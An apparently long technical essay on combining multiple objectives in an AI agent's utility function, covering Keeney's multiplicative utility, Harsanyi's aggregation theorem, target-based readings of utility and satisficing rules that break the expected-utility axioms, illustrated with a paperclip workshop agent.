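With three or more objectives, Keeney also assumes preferential independence, which means that the agent's trade-offs between two objectives don't depend on the levels of the rest. It is enough if this holds for every pair that includes one particular objective, and if that objective is utility independent of the others. The utility is then either a sum or a function that satisfies

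1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)…

The constant k determines every interaction between the objectives. It is positive if the weights kᵢ add up to less than 1, and between −1 and 0 if they add up to more. If they add up to exactly 1, the utility is a plain sum.

A designer can check these conditions by asking questions about one or two objectives at a time. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, applied the conditions to a six-objective problem about Mexico City's airport. For his doctorate, he studied how a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital weighed running short against letting it expire, and confirmed that her preferences had the independence he needed.

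If every objective is utility independent but the trade-offs between pairs may vary, a more general formula applies. This formula, given in Keeney's *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* (1974), has a separate coefficient for each objective, each pair, each group of three and so on, so four objectives require 15 coefficients. In an early application that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem used the formula to model how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing from the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the remaining fuel. They compared the formula with the pilots' choices in forty pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory.

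### Both goals or neither

Scoring each goal as 1 if the agent meets it and 0 if it doesn't gives the following expected utilities.

| Rule | Lottery A | Lottery B | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, u₁ + u₂ | 1 | 1 | is indifferent |
| Product, u₁u₂ | 0.5 | 0 | prefers A |
| Square root of the sum | 0.71 | 1 | prefers B |

The two lotteries still have equal expected sums when each objective has diminishing returns. If success scores 0.982 and failure 0, as with 100 clips or none in the workshop, each lottery is worth 0.982. Unequal weights don't change this equality. Suppose the owner can sell the clips only if nobody got hurt making them. Lottery A then gives a 50% chance of a sale and lottery B gives none, but the additive agent would choose B to save a few cents. So a sum with diminishing returns isn't conjunctive in this sense, because the agent places no extra value on meeting its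 goals together.

The product agent prefers A. It would even prefer a one-in-a-million chance of meeting both goals to B, which it considers no better than certain failure on both. This indifference makes the agent dangerous once one goal has failed. If the wire runs out and no clips get made, the product is 0 whether or not somebody gets hurt, so the agent has no reason to prevent an injury.

Keeney's formula offers a compromise. Suppose clips without safety are worth 0.1 and safety without clips is worth 0.5, which leaves a bonus of 0.4 for achieving both. Lottery A is worth 0.5 and lottery B 0.3, so the agent still prefers A. Preventing an injury is now worth 0.5 if the clips have failed and 0.9 if they have succeeded. In general, lottery B is worth half of k₁ + k₂, so an agent using this formula prefers A exactly when k₁ + k₂ is less than 1.

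Negative scores cause a separate problem for products. If one objective scores −2, raising the other from 1 to 3 lowers the product from −2 to −6, so the agent has an incentive to do worse on the objective that is going well. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that a multiplicative utility with neither a ceiling nor a floor always reverses some preferences in this way. Scores between 0 and 1 avoid the problem.

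An agent that maximizes a concave function of the sum, such as its square root, prefers B because B rules out total failure. This preference suits goals that can replace each other, such as getting wire from either of two suppliers when one delivery is enough. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* draws a parallel with machines, some of which stop when any part fails, while others keep running as long as one part works.

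A designer can produce this preference for B by accident, by applying the exponential to the sum of the levels instead of to each level separately. The function 1 − exp(−(x₁ + x₂)) has a ceiling and diminishing returns, like the sum of separate exponentials, but once either level is high, the other adds almost nothing. If success means level 4 and failure means level 0, the function gives A a value of 0.50 and B a value of 0.98.

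People lean toward B when they are paid by the number of successes. In Hong, Fan and Wang's *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), about 2,600 participants each played a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. When the promotion would raise either customer's chance of buying by the same amount, participants tended to choose the customer who was already more likely to buy. Compared with promoting to the other customer, this makes exactly one sale more likely and zero or two sales less likely. The tendency was about half as strong among participants who saw the probability of each total, so many participants were probably following a rule of thumb. An agent trained to imitate such choices might learn to favor B even when its owner needs the goals achieved together.

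### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

A famous theorem seems to rule out everything but the sum. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi considered how a society should rank lotteries that its members also rank. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his three assumptions:

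- The society's ranking satisfies the VNM axioms.
- Each member's ranking satisfies them too.
- If every member finds lottery P at least as good as lottery Q, so does the society. If, in addition, at least one member strictly prefers P, the society strictly prefers P.

The society then ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights. To apply the theorem to a single agent, we can replace the members with objectives, each with its own VNM ranking of lotteries.

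The proof uses only expected utilities. If two lotteries have the same expected utility on every objective, the third assumption makes them equally good overall, so the agent's overall expected utility depends only on the expected utilities for the separate objectives. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion mixes these separate expected utilities in that proportion, and by the VNM theorem it mixes the overall expected utilities in the same way. Overall expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the separate ones, plus a constant, because no other function has this property for every mixture.

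Under the third assumption, the agent must be indifferent between A and B, because each goal has a 50% chance under either lottery and the two lotteries therefore tie on each objective. Keeney derives the sum from a similar assumption about two individuals at a time. He calls it "apparently innocuous" and says it is powerful because it treats the balance between individuals as unimportant. Ignoring balance in this way is the main objection to Harsanyi's theorem when an agent must meet its goals together.

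A defender of the theorem can reply that the list of objectives was incomplete. If the owner needs clips and safety together, then a saleable order is a third objective. It has a 50% chance under A and none under B, so the objectives' rankings no longer agree that the lotteries are equal, and the theorem no longer requires indifference. The agent can maximize

0.1u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂,

which is a weighted sum of three objectives and also the compromise between a sum and a product described above. This reply saves the theorem but takes away most of its force, because a designer can turn any interaction between objectives into another objective.

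Diamond (1967), in a comment on Harsanyi's paper, also objected on grounds of fairness to applying the independence axiom to societies. If it is equally good to give a prize to either of two people, independence makes tossing a coin for it no better than handing it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss fairer. The usual answer is to count the fair toss as part of the outcome, so that winning the prize by a toss is a different outcome from being picked to receive it. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish equality of prospects, which lotteries A and B both give, from equality of results, which only A gives.

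Fairness hardly matters to a workshop whose objectives are clips and money, since neither has a claim to an equal chance. It would matter if the objectives represented different people's wishes, which is one use Smith and colleagues intend for their functions. People may also disagree about probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato explain that Harsanyi's theorem then fails. An agent that uses one set of probabilities for all its objectives avoids that problem.

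The longest-running dispute over the theorem is whether the utilities being summed measure well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that VNM utility describes which gambles a person would take and may not measure how well off the person is. If it doesn't, a sum of VNM utilities isn't the total well-being that utilitarians wanted to maximize. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" didn't refer to one exact numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to use gambles to fix the scale. In her view, the dispute is mostly about words.

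Designers face a practical version of this dispute, because in a sum the curve for clips determines both how much priority clips get when they lag behind other objectives and which gambles the agent takes when only clips are at stake. With the workshop's exponential, the agent prefers 50 clips for certain (utility 0.865) to an 85% chance of 100 clips (expected utility 0.834), although the gamble yields 85 clips on average. A designer therefore can't use a sum both to give lagging objectives priority and to make the agent maximize average output.

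### What a sum of exponentials does achieve

Even without caring whether its successes come together, an agent with a sum of exponentials won't sacrifice one objective without limit. Suppose it has n equally weighted objectives, each with the utility 1 − exp(−x). If every level is 0, the total is 0. Now let one objective fall to −s, where it scores 1 − exp(s). Each of the other n − 1 objectives scores less than 1 however well it does, so the total is below

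(n − 1) + 1 − exp(s) = n − exp(s).

This limit reaches 0 when s equals ln n, the natural logarithm of n, and is negative for any larger s. The agent would therefore rather leave every objective at 0 than let one fall short by ln n or more, however much the others gained. The threshold is 1.39 for four objectives, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. The agent would accept a smaller shortfall if the other objectives gained enough. With four objectives, a shortfall of 1 lowers total utility by 1.72, and the other three make up for it if each rises above about 0.85.

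More generally, if the lowest level in one outcome is at least ln n above the lowest level in another, the agent prefers the first outcome. The constant doesn't affect the comparison, so we can treat exp(−x) as the penalty for an objective at level x. If the lowest level in the first outcome is m, its penalties add up to at most n × exp(−m). The lowest level in the second outcome is at most m − ln n, so that objective alone has a penalty of at least n × exp(−m), and the others add more.

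In this sense, Smith and colleagues are right to call such sums a soft form of maximin, the rule of making the lowest objective as high as possible. Inside the margin, though, the agent may neglect the lowest objective. With four objectives, for example, it prefers having three at level 3 and one at level 0 (a total of 2.85) to having all four at level 0.5 (a total of 1.57).

The ceiling provides this guarantee. The logarithmic function that Smith and colleagues prefer has no ceiling, so success on other objectives can in principle offset any shortfall, though a single other objective would have to reach a level of about 190 million to offset a shortfall of 3.

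The exponential needs a floor to handle every infinite lottery, and the guarantee still holds if the floor is low enough. With n objectives, a shortfall of ln n gives an objective a score of exactly −(n − 1). A floor below −(n − 1) doesn't affect the score until the shortfall exceeds ln n, and any such shortfall still subtracts more than the other objectives can add. With four objectives and a floor of −2, however, one objective could collapse completely and the other three could outweigh it by reaching level 3. A floor that takes effect at a shortfall of 10 is low enough for about 22,000 objectives.

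The guarantee doesn't cover small risks. With four objectives at level 0, a shortfall of 5 in one of them lowers utility by 147. As continuity leads us to expect, the agent will accept nearly a 2% chance of that shortfall if the other three objectives are certain to rise high enough.

### Where the weights and scales come from

With unequal weights, the threshold for objective i becomes ln(W/wᵢ), where W is the sum of the weights. The weights therefore determine how far the agent can let each objective fall. The workshop's weights give a threshold of 0.69 for safety and 1.79 each for clips, money and options.

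Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not what they are. Each objective's utility has an arbitrary scale, and doubling an objective's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. Somebody has to decide how much a gain on one objective is worth in terms of another. Keeney compares this with Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining rankings can satisfy five reasonable conditions. Many methods that combine utilities instead satisfy similar conditions, but they require comparing one individual's gains with another's. Either a "benevolent dictator" or the group as a whole has to make those comparisons, and Keeney accepts that a group may fail to agree.

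His method for finding the weights of a sum starts by scaling each objective from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The designer asks the owner to imagine every objective at its worst and to say which one they would most like to raise to its best. Suppose the owner chooses safety. The designer then asks how far safety would have to rise to be worth as much as a full order of clips. If the answer is one third of the way up the utility scale, safety has three times the weight of clips. If the owner gives the same answer for money and options, and the weights add up to 1, safety gets 1/2 and the other three get 1/6 each, which are the workshop's proportions.

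For a multiplicative agent, the weights needn't add up to 1, so the designer needs a different question to find them. The owner can compare certain success on one objective alone with a gamble in which either every objective succeeds or every objective fails. The weight of that objective is the probability of success that makes the owner indifferent between the two. If the weights add up to less than 1, the owner wants the objectives achieved together, and an additive utility function would misrepresent that preference.

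Weights have no meaning without the ranges they apply to. In 1972, a committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms, divided 100% of the weight among twelve measures of the company's success. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, listed the committee's failure to explicitly consider the range of each measure as a shortcoming. Professional development, for example, had a weight of 5% and ranged from 0 to 2% of the company's fees. If the range had been 0 to 4%, the same weight would have made each percentage point worth about half as much.

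Some items on the list also overlapped. A later committee removed the ability to attract shareholders' investment from the list, because retained earnings and pay already covered it. Counting the same thing twice in a sum gives it unintended extra weight.

The committee had also set a target for staff qualifications that the company could overshoot. It scored a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and put the ideal average at 2.25. On reflection this seemed too high, because if a quarter of the professional staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates to reach it.

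Scales, like targets, must not depend on which options are available. Suppose the agent rescales safety from 0 to 1 each time it gets a new list of plans. If the worst plan risks a cut finger, that plan scores 0. After somebody adds a plan that could kill a worker, the first plan scores close to 1, and the agent becomes willing to risk the cut for a few more clips. Keeney avoids this by keeping the original scale, or by converting the weights whenever the scale changes, so that the agent's preferences stay the same.

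With exponential utilities, the unit of measurement matters even more, because it determines how quickly returns diminish. The workshop agent, which measures clips in batches of 25, turns down the plan for 1,000 clips because the 2% risk of injury is above its limit of 0.64%. If it measured clips in batches of 100 and nothing else changed, 100 clips would score only 0.632 and the larger plan would add 0.368. The agent would then choose the larger plan, because its limit on the risk of injury would rise to 12.9%. Changing the weight on clips can't fully undo this, because the curve has a different shape.

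Smith and colleagues tested the effect of scale by multiplying either the task score or the safety score by factors from 0.01 to 100. In one test world, an agent has to move a box that blocks its way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or take a few more steps and push it somewhere it can be moved again. The researchers judged the agents by a separate score that penalized leaving the box against a wall.

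An agent that added its two scores averaged about −15 in the original units. Multiplying the safety score by 100 raised the agent's average to 10.9, and dividing the task score by 100 instead raised it to 10.8. The results are nearly the same because only the ratio between the two scales matters when the scores are added. For the agent with Smith and colleagues' preferred function, the same two changes gave averages of 3.8 and 10.9. Both changes make safety count 100 times as much relative to the task, but they put the scores on different parts of the function's curve.

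Scaling up the safety score didn't always make the agent with the curved function behave better. In another test world, where the agent carries bottles that break if it drops them, its average was 1.4 with the safety score divided by 100, 6.5 in the original units and −3.5 with the safety score multiplied by 100. These averages cover all of training, so they include mistakes the agents made while still learning.

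## Is aiming for "good enough" the same as maximising the chance of meeting a target?

If an agent has a single objective, and more of it is never worse, then maximizing a bounded utility also maximizes the agent's chance of meeting a target. The target is usually uncertain, and the utility function describes how likely each possible target is. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995) proved this for lotteries with known probabilities in *Expected Utility without Utility*. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Savage's theory, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities.

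The result also explains why the workshop agent's choices depended on whether it measured clips in batches of 25 or 100. With an exponential utility, the batch size is the average target.

### Reading utility as a probability

In the earlier workshop example, the agent's utilities were 0 for no clips and an injury, 0.8 for 60 safe clips and 1 for 100 safe clips. Suppose the owner has a target but hasn't told the agent what it is. There is an 80% chance that 60 safe clips are enough and a 20% chance that the owner needs all 100. Sixty safe clips meet the target with probability 0.8, and 100 meet it for certain. A gamble with a 70% chance of 100 safe clips and a 30% chance of no clips and an injury meets it with probability 0.7. These probabilities equal the agent's expected utilities for the three options.

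For the general case, rescale the utility function u so that it runs from 0 to 1. If it never falls as the level rises, it has the properties of a distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no more than x. Call that quantity the target T, so that u(x) = P(T ≤ x). (If u jumps at some level, that level must get the higher value, just as exactly 100 clips meet a target of 100.) For a lottery X that gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

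p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … = p₁P(T ≤ x₁) + p₂P(T ≤ x₂) + … = P(T ≤ X).

The left side is expected utility and the right side is the chance of meeting the target. The last step requires the target to be independent of the lottery, meaning that learning the lottery's result doesn't change the probability of each possible target.

Bordley and LiCalzi point out that a VNM utility, such as the 0.8 for 60 clips, already comes from a probability in a gamble. The target interpretation also treats this number as the probability that 60 clips meets the target.

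### Certain and uncertain targets

If the target is known to be 100 clips, utility is 0 for fewer than 100 clips and 1 for 100 or more. This is Simon's division of results into unsatisfactory and satisfactory. Expected utility is then the probability of making at least 100 clips.

An agent with this utility doesn't care how far it falls short. It prefers a 51% chance of 100 clips, with nothing otherwise, to 99 clips for certain. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes the same behavior in an investor who wants the best chance of turning a fixed budget into a target sum larger than safe interest would provide. The best strategy essentially leaves the investor with either exactly the target or nothing. Any money beyond the target, or left over after missing it, would have been better spent on making success more likely.

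If the agent is uncertain about the target, its utility rises along an S-shaped curve instead of jumping at a threshold. Suppose the target has a normal distribution with a mean of 100 clips and a standard deviation of 10. Then 90 clips have a utility of 0.16, 100 have 0.5 and 110 have 0.84. The agent still gambles when it expects to fall short, preferring a coin toss between 80 and 100 clips (0.26) to 90 for certain. Above 100 it becomes cautious and prefers 110 for certain to a toss between 100 and 120 (0.74). In *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, LiCalzi (1998) uses this curve to explain why people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments tended to take risks when facing losses and avoid them when facing gains. They would behave this way if they thought the most likely target was close to their reference point, the level from which they count gains and losses.

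The exponential utility is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/m),

which for levels from zero up is the distribution function of an exponentially distributed target with mean m. With batches of 25 clips, m is 25. Half of the possible targets are then below about 17 clips, and 100 clips meet the target 98.2% of the time. With batches of 100, the mean target is 100 clips, and making 100 succeeds only 63.2% of the time. Changing the unit therefore amounts to assuming that the owner needs four times as many clips on average, which is why the agent became willing to accept a higher risk of injury for more of them.

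Neither version describes an owner who wants about 100 clips, because the most likely exponential targets are close to zero. Bordley and LiCalzi call such a target conservative. Every utility function with diminishing returns implies a target of this kind, because the target's probability density is the slope of the utility function, which falls as the number of clips rises.

The exponential distribution is also memoryless. If 50 clips turn out not to be enough, the expected number still needed is 25, the same as at the start. An agent with this utility therefore makes the same choices between gambles on extra clips whether it already has none or 1,000. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that only exponential and straight-line utilities have this property.

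### Set points need a range

A set-point agent counts 150 clips as worse than 100, so its utility falls beyond the set point. A distribution function never falls, and no minimum target can describe this agent. It needs a range with uncertain ends L and R, and a utility equal to the probability that the level lies between them:

u(x) = P(L ≤ x ≤ R).

The squared penalty fits this form if it is capped. Suppose it stops growing 20 clips from a set point of 100. Within that distance, the rescaled utility of x clips is 1 − (x − 100)²/400. This is the probability that the owner tolerates an error of that size, when the tolerance is at most 20 clips and large tolerances are more likely than small ones. For example, 90 clips are acceptable with probability 0.75.

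Yan, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis*, construct a set-point utility from a single uncertain target whose most likely value is the set point. They score shortfalls with the part of the target's distribution below the set point and excesses with the part above it, rescaling each part so that the set point scores 1. The result is the probability of landing in a range whose lower end comes from the first part and whose upper end comes from the second, though they acknowledge that it isn't an ordinary probability of meeting the original target.

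Two agents with the same set point can therefore treat risk in opposite ways. If the target's density rises linearly from 80 clips to 100 and falls linearly to 120, Yan and colleagues' method gives 90 clips a utility of 0.25. Their agent therefore prefers a coin toss between 80 and 100 clips, which has an expected utility of 0.5, to a certain 90. The agent with the squared penalty also values the toss at 0.5 but prefers the certain 90.

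### When the target and the lottery are linked

Independence between the lottery and the target fails in ordinary situations. For example, a customer might need either 50 or 150 clips, with equal probability. One plan makes the number the customer needs. Another makes 150 when the customer needs 50, and 50 when the customer needs 150. Both plans give a 50% chance of each quantity, so a utility function of clips alone must rate them equally. Yet the first plan always satisfies the customer, and the second does so only half the time. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) concludes more generally that an agent with such a target must consider how each lottery varies with the target, as well as the lottery's own probabilities.

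The agent can still satisfy the VNM axioms if the outcome includes the customer's order. Utility is then 1 when there are enough clips for that order and 0 otherwise. Bordley and LiCalzi use a similar method for an investor whose target return depends on inflation. The investor sets one target for high inflation and another for low, works out the chance of meeting each, and averages the two chances, weighting each by the probability of that rate of inflation.

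People often adjust their targets toward the results they get. Bordley and LiCalzi show that this link between target and result doesn't affect whether they succeed, as long as the adjustment is only partial. If the target was 100 clips and the agent made 60, moving the target halfway, to 80, still leaves it unmet. If the agent made 120, moving the target to 110 still leaves it met.

### Several targets, in series or in parallel

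Bordley and Kirkwood extended the idea to several objectives in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*. They call a decision maker target-oriented if utility depends only on which targets the outcome meets. With four objectives, there are 16 combinations of met and unmet targets, each with its own utility. Setting the utility of meeting none to 0 and of meeting all to 1 leaves 14 utilities to choose.

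For two objectives, as Yan and colleagues write it out, the utility of an outcome is

u = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)P₁₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances that the outcome meets each target, P₁₂ is the chance that it meets both, and k₁ and k₂ are the values of meeting only the first or only the second. If the targets are independent of each other, P₁₂ is P₁ × P₂ and this becomes Keeney's formula for two objectives.

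Bordley and Kirkwood compare an agent that needs both targets to a machine with its parts in series. For this agent, k₁ and k₂ are 0 and utility is P₁₂. They compare an agent that needs only one target to a machine with its parts in parallel. For this agent, k₁ and k₂ are 1 and utility is P₁ + P₂ − P₁₂.

The workshop's careful plan reaches level 4 on clips and level 3 on each of the other objectives. With independent exponential targets of mean 1 on each objective, it meets all four with probability 0.84 and misses all four only about once in 440,000 cases. In the parallel case, two such targets give a utility of

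1 − exp(−x₁) × exp(−x₂) = 1 − exp(−(x₁ + x₂)).

A designer who applies the exponential to the total of the levels has therefore built an agent that needs only one of its targets.

The weighted sum of separate exponentials lies between these cases. It corresponds to an inspector who picks one objective at random after the work is done and checks only whether its target was met. In the workshop, the inspector picks safety half the time and each other objective one time in six, and the careful plan passes with probability 0.96. The inspector never checks two targets together, so the agent gains nothing extra from meeting both.

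Designers can also combine series and parallel requirements. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of a house that is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if it has both a good location and adequate facilities. If these three conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the house is worth buying with probability 0.7.

### Where separate targets fail

With one objective, every bounded, non-decreasing utility corresponds to some target. Tsetlin and Winkler (2006) found in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* that this isn't true with several objectives. Some utility functions aren't joint distribution functions, and some don't describe a target-oriented agent.

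The function u(x, y) = x + y − xy, with x and y between 0 and 1, shows why these are different failures. If it were a joint distribution function, it would give the chance that both targets are met. The probability that the targets lie in the rectangle from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) would then be

u(x₂, y₂) − u(x₁, y₂) − u(x₂, y₁) + u(x₁, y₁).

For the function x + y − xy, the expression equals −(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁), which is negative, and for the whole square it is −1. A probability can't be negative, so the function isn't a distribution function. But it also equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), the chance of meeting at least one of two independent targets, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It therefore still describes a target-oriented agent with parallel targets.

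An order for 100 clips shared between two workshops gives a utility that no pair of separate targets can produce. Utility is 1 if the workshops make at least 100 clips between them and 0 otherwise. If neither has made any clips yet, 50 from one workshop add no utility, but 50 from each fill the order. If each has already made 40, then 20 more from either workshop fill the order, and another 20 from the other add nothing. The workshops' contributions are complements in the first case, which requires k₁ + k₂ to be less than 1 in the two-target formula, and substitutes in the second, which requires it to be more than 1.

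The solution here is to make the total number of clips the objective. More generally, Castagnoli and Li Calzi let the target be a complete outcome and count it as met when the agent's outcome is at least as good overall. This works for lists of levels as well as single numbers, but the agent must already know how it ranks the lists. Separate targets can help a designer construct that ranking. *Attribute Dominance Utility* develops this approach for utility functions that resemble joint distribution functions, so analysts can assess them with the methods for joint probabilities.

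### Satisficing vindicated, or maximizing renamed?

An expected-utility maximiser can be described as maximising its chance of meeting a target, but it is still maximising. Unlike Simon's satisficer, it prefers a 99.9% chance of meeting the target to a 99% chance. Bordley and LiCalzi say that they keep optimising as the guide to rational decisions and borrow only the language of targets from satisficing. LiCalzi likewise treats maximising expected utility and maximising the chance of meeting a target as different languages for one model, with the same axioms and the same observable choices.

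The imagined target can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If levels start at 0 and the target is exponentially distributed with mean 1, level 0 has no chance of success. If the designer extends the range down to a floor of −10, rescaling the same utility function makes the target's distribution start at −10, and level 0 then succeeds with probability 99.995%. The agent's preferences between lotteries over levels above 0 haven't changed. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target might represent what the agent would get by walking away from the choice, a threshold it doesn't know exactly, or a fair standard for someone in its position, but they find none of these interpretations completely convincing.

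The equivalence means more when somebody really needs a certain amount. An agent that places no value on anything beyond that amount then need not be irrational, and part of the designer's problem becomes a factual question about how much is needed. Bordley and LiCalzi contrast government contractors, who often have exact specifications, with commercial firms, which have to estimate what their customers require. A firm can investigate its customers' needs more easily than it can decide how much utility a thousandth paperclip has.

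A real target also gives the agent a reason to find out what the target is. An agent that wants to meet today's order can phone the customer and, if the customer needs only 10 clips, make 10 and save the wire. An agent that values clips according to 1 − exp(−x/25) has no reason to call. Once the first agent can ask before it starts work, its output depends on the target, so the independence condition fails and a utility function of clips alone no longer describes its choices.

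## Which satisficing rules break the axioms, and what does breaking them cost?

Most satisficing rules that break the VNM axioms break independence, because they apply a target to a whole plan instead of to each possible outcome. Giving one objective strict priority over another breaks continuity, and refusing to compare objectives breaks completeness. An agent that breaks an axiom may pay for something it could have kept for free, depending on how it plans ahead.

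Independence implies that a coin toss between two plans is never better than the better plan, but many of these rules violate this condition. If A ≽ B, then mixing each with A gives ½A + ½A ≽ ½B + ½A, and the left side is A.

### Targets for the average result

One of the rules in Simon's 1953 draft accepts a plan if its expected result reaches the target. Suppose the workshop agent considers all plans that average at least 100 clips equally good, and ranks the others by their average. It is then indifferent between 100 clips for certain and 150 for certain. Now suppose both plans depend on a delivery that has a 50% chance of arriving, and the agent makes nothing if it doesn't arrive. The averages fall to 50 and 75, so the agent prefers the 150-clip plan, although independence requires it to stay indifferent.

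Applying the cap to each outcome solves this. If clips beyond 100 add no utility, both plans are worth 100 when they are certain and 50 when they depend on the delivery.

Suppose an agent has two objectives and a target for the average level of each. An objective's surplus is its level minus its target. Replacing the two targets with a single requirement that the smaller surplus in each outcome average at least zero is stricter. For example, suppose a plan gives surpluses of (3, −1) or (−1, 3) with equal chance. Each surplus averages 1, so the plan meets both targets. The smaller surplus is −1 in both outcomes, so its average is −1 and the plan fails the single requirement.

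No other way of scoring outcomes reproduces the two targets. If two plans each have an average score below the required level, so does a coin toss between them. But a plan that yields (3, −1) for certain misses one target, a plan that yields (−1, 3) for certain misses the other, and a coin toss between them meets both. The smaller of the two average surpluses reproduces the targets exactly, but it isn't an expected utility because it combines the objectives after averaging.

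### Aspiration-based agents

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents around targets of this kind. They worry that an agent maximizing a badly specified objective will take extreme actions. Their agent instead receives a list of measurements and a set of acceptable averages for them, called an aspiration set. For example, the instruction might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The measurements needn't be things anybody wants more of, and the agent never combines them into one value.

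The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of its actions' outcomes and can never return to an earlier situation. It first computes which averages the agent can still reach from each situation. With one measurement, these form an interval between the averages of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring policies. With several measurements, the reachable set can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two measurements. Each corner is the average result of one reference policy.

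The agent then mixes actions to meet its target on average. Suppose it wants an average of 100 clips, but the action it prefers yields an average of 120. It can choose with equal probability between that action and one that yields an average of 80. Because a second action can offset the first, the agent can consider almost any action for reasons unrelated to the target.

It also has to adjust its target after chance events. Suppose the agent starts a machine that is equally likely to run well, allowing up to 300 clips, or badly, allowing up to 100. Before starting the machine, the agent can reach any average from 0 to 200, so its target of 100 is halfway up that range. The algorithm keeps this relative position, so the agent aims for 150 clips if the machine runs well and 50 if it runs badly. Aiming for 100 in both cases would also meet the target, and Dima and colleagues suggest favoring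 actions that reduce this variation in the number of clips.

They also propose several safety criteria for choosing among actions. One steers the agent away from situations where it could make its surroundings very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. Another keeps it close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria and suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

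This agent's standard of acceptability violates independence. Suppose the acceptable averages run from 90 to 110 clips. Making no clips for certain and making 200 for certain are both unacceptable, but a coin toss between them averages 100 and is acceptable. The agent therefore prefers the toss to both unacceptable plans, however it ranks those two against each other.

### Combining after averaging

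An agent that maximizes its lowest expected level has the same problem. Suppose it can get levels of (1, 0) or (0, 1) on two objectives. The lowest level is 0 either way. A coin toss between them gives each objective an expected level of ½, so the agent prefers the toss to either of its possible results.

Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish between the utility of the expected returns, where a return is the total reward from one run of a task, and the expected utility of the returns. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the expected utility of the returns when the result of each run matters, and the utility of the expected returns when the average over many runs matters. They also propose a utility for satisficing agents that falls on both sides of a set point ω:

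u = −|ω − total reward|.

Suppose the target ω is 100 clips a day and a machine makes either 0 or 200 with equal probability. The expected utility is −100, because the machine misses by 100 every day. The utility of the expected return is 0, the same as for a machine that always makes exactly 100. If a customer collects 100 clips every evening, −100 is the sensible score. If a warehouse stores the clips and ships them once a year, the unreliable machine is nearly as good as the steady one, because its daily average over 250 working days will typically be within about 5 clips of the target.

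However, the warehouse doesn't need an agent that violates the axioms. The outcome that matters is the year's total, and an agent that maximizes the expected utility of that total also rates the unreliable machine highly. Taking the utility of the expected returns is a shortcut that works when many independent results average out, but it can lead to a very bad choice for a single order.

The shortcut is popular partly because it is easier to compute. Standard learning algorithms add up rewards step by step. This doesn't work when the utility function is curved, because the value of the next clip depends on how many the agent has already made. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent may then have to track its past rewards as well as its current situation.

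An agent that averages each objective over the possible outcomes and then combines the averages still gives every plan a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an agent's objectives in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that all of them rank the agent's possible policies completely and transitively. A designer who checks only those two axioms could therefore easily miss a failure of independence.

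### Limits on the chance of failure

Designers often prefer to limit a risk rather than weigh it against other objectives. In Dima and colleagues' framework, such a limit is a target for an average. For example, if a measurement is 1 when somebody gets hurt and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of an injury.

Suppose the workshop agent makes as many clips as it can on average while keeping the risk of injury at or below 1%. It rejects the fast plan, which makes 1,000 clips with a 2% risk, and chooses the careful plan, which makes 100 with no risk. Now suppose that either plan can go ahead only if a delivery arrives, which has a 50% chance. The fast plan's overall risk falls to 1%, so the agent switches to it. If the delivery arrives, the risk returns to 2%, and an agent that reapplies its limit will abandon the plan it chose.

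Simon's strictest rule, which requires every possible result to be satisfactory, also violates independence. Suppose a plan that makes 100 clips for certain is satisfactory, and a plan that makes none is not. A third plan makes 100 clips but has a one-in-a-million chance of making none. The rule treats this plan as unsatisfactory, just like the plan that always makes none, but independence requires the agent to prefer the third plan to the one that always makes none.

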